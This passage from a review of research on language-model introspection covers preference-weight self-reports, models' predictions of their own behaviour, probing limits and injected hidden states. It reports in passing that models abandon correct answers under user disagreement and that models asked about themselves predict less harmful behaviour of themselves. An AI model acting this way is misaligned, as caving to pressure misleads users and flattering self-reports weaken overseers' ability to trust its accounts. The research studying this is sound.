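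Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people. One of them, Macbeth, always chose between flats. The researchers randomly assigned weights from −100 to +100 to his preferences for five features, such as size and ceiling height. The models saw 50 of each person's choices but never the weights.

The models learned to choose roughly as these people would. In a separate conversation, they were asked how much weight they gave each feature. Their answers correlated with the weights they actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats cannot explain the result.

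Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the people and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, so the models could evidently have given more information about the preferences in their earlier reports. Training also improved the models' reports about preferences that the researchers had not taught them.

Singh and colleagues accept that this study has strong controls, but they note that the models may have stored knowledge about their preferences without observing a decision as it happened. This affects whether the reports count as introspection, but it may not matter to a user who only wants an accurate account of how the model weighs ceiling height.

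### Predicting their own behaviour

Models do much worse when asked how often they would behave in a certain way. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' predictions with their measured behaviour in nine sets of tests. In one of them, the models answered questions on different subjects, and the researchers measured how often they abandoned a correct answer when someone disagreed. The models had to predict this rate for each subject. Across all nine sets, the average correlations between predictions and behaviour were:

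| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's answer about itself, from a description | +0.04 |
| Model's answer about AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 |
| Model's answer about itself, with the exact test items | +0.24 |
| Model's answer about AI agents in general, with the exact test items | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact test items | +0.35 |
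| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

Seeing the test items helped, but asking a model about itself gave no advantage over asking about AI agents in general. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 was too small to show that the general question was better. Asking a model about itself did consistently make it predict less harmful behaviour.

The study included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. On the four sets of tests used for this comparison, their direct self-reports were not significantly better than those of smaller models. The uncertainty was too large to rule out a modest improvement.

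Some of the low scores came from models that gave the same answer every time. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would abandon a correct answer 0% of the time in every subject, so its answers contained no information about where it did so most often. Some tests also measured little that was specific to any one model. For instance, models mostly had difficulty with the same subjects, so other models' results were enough to predict most of the variation.

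Blandfort and Pawar did not examine the models' hidden states, so their results do not show where the information was lost. The results suggest that a model may not represent, at any single moment, how often it behaves a certain way across many situations. A model might give in to 30% of objections about law without its hidden states representing that rate when someone asks about it. Its weights would still determine how it responds to each objection, so someone could find the rate by running the model many times.

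This could explain why models do better on narrower questions. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of tests called Introspect-Bench. In one, a model predicts a particular word of the answer it would give to a prompt. In another, it predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length. The models had to make these predictions without writing out any reasoning. On average, they predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it, and a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

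A model could succeed at the word test by silently working out its answer and reporting one word of it. This would give it an advantage over other models even if it couldn't describe its hidden states. The preferences that Plunkett and colleagues taught are also relevant to each choice, so they may be active whenever a model considers one. By contrast, no single conversation requires a model to work out how often it gives in to objections.

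### What a failed probe leaves open

When a probe fails, the information may still be present, as Sevetlidis pointed out. Most of the probes in these experiments are *linear*, meaning that they multiply each number in the hidden state by a fixed weight and add up the results. Suppose two numbers in a hidden state can each be 0 or 1, and the model is uncertain exactly when they differ. The two numbers determine whether the model is uncertain, but no weighted sum can separate the cases where they differ from those where they match. A linear probe measures only the information that a weighted sum can extract.

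A probe may also miss information because it is applied in the wrong place. In one of Ferrara's tests on Llama, the injection entered the network after layer 16, at tokens before the report, so the report's token could not receive the injected information until layer 17. Before then, probes on this token identified the correct one of seven conditions 37% to 46% of the time, using only clues in the altered text. From layer 17 onwards, they were right at least 99% of the time. The network's connections, rather than the probes' low accuracy, show that the injected information was absent from that token in the earlier layers.

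A probe can also outperform a model's own answers because the model misunderstands the question. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open models could identify if a user's request needed outside information, further processing or an action such as making a booking. Probes on the models' hidden states got all three answers right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests, while the models did substantially worse when asked to classify the requests in words. But the probes learned from 1,600 labelled requests, and the models saw only four examples. Some categories also had special rules. "Find a hotel", for example, did not count as a request to act, even if the user would probably want to book one. The models may therefore have had the relevant information but misunderstood the categories.

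### Injected and ordinary states

Choo and colleagues used the states that models produce when they process normal requests. Most of the other evidence comes from injections, and injected states may not resemble ordinary ones. An injection can add a vector several times as long as a typical hidden state, or create a combination of numbers that no text would produce. Nothing in ordinary training would have taught models to report such changes. Lindsey calls injection an unnatural setting and says it is unclear how the results apply to normal use.

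Tests with injected states could underestimate or overestimate how well a model reports its ordinary states. A model that cannot name an injected emotion might still accurately report its uncertainty about a historical date, because it has had many chances to learn when its answers are wrong. Another model might detect an injection only because it is so unusual, and an ordinary state would not provide that clue. Injections are best suited to testing whether a particular difference in state can affect a report when the text stays the same. To find out how well models report ordinary states, researchers also need tests that use those states and check that nobody could have guessed the answers from the text.

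### How to detect a real limit

None of these experiments shows that a model's report was too short to distinguish the states it could describe. Ferrara's models had five options for five kinds of trial, and OLMo had nine possible answers for nine sentences. A test for a capacity limit would need more states than possible reports.

Suppose researchers inject a model with one of 16 equally likely states, each a combination of four independent features that can be present or absent, and let the model choose from only four replies. By the counting argument, a reader can then identify the state at most 25% of the time. The maximum is 50% with eight possible replies and 100% with sixteen. If the number of replies is what limits the model, its score should approach each maximum after enough training and rise when the researchers allow more replies. If it scores 10% in all three cases, something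 else is limiting it.

The researchers could then use Sperling's method and wait until after the injection to say which feature they are asking about. If the model answers correctly whichever feature they choose, all four were available to it, and it left some out only because the report was too small. If the model still fails after training, they should look for the information with several kinds of probe.

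If every probe fails, researchers can sometimes prove from the network's connections that the information is absent. In a standard language model, each token's hidden state after the final layer is used only to choose the next token. Suppose researchers alter this state for an early token but keep the next token the same. The change then has no effect on anything the model computes for later tokens, so its later reports would be the same with or without it. Training the model to report the change, allowing longer answers or asking more questions would not help. Researchers could use this alteration to check their methods, because any probe or trained model that seemed to detect it from later tokens would have to be using some other clue.
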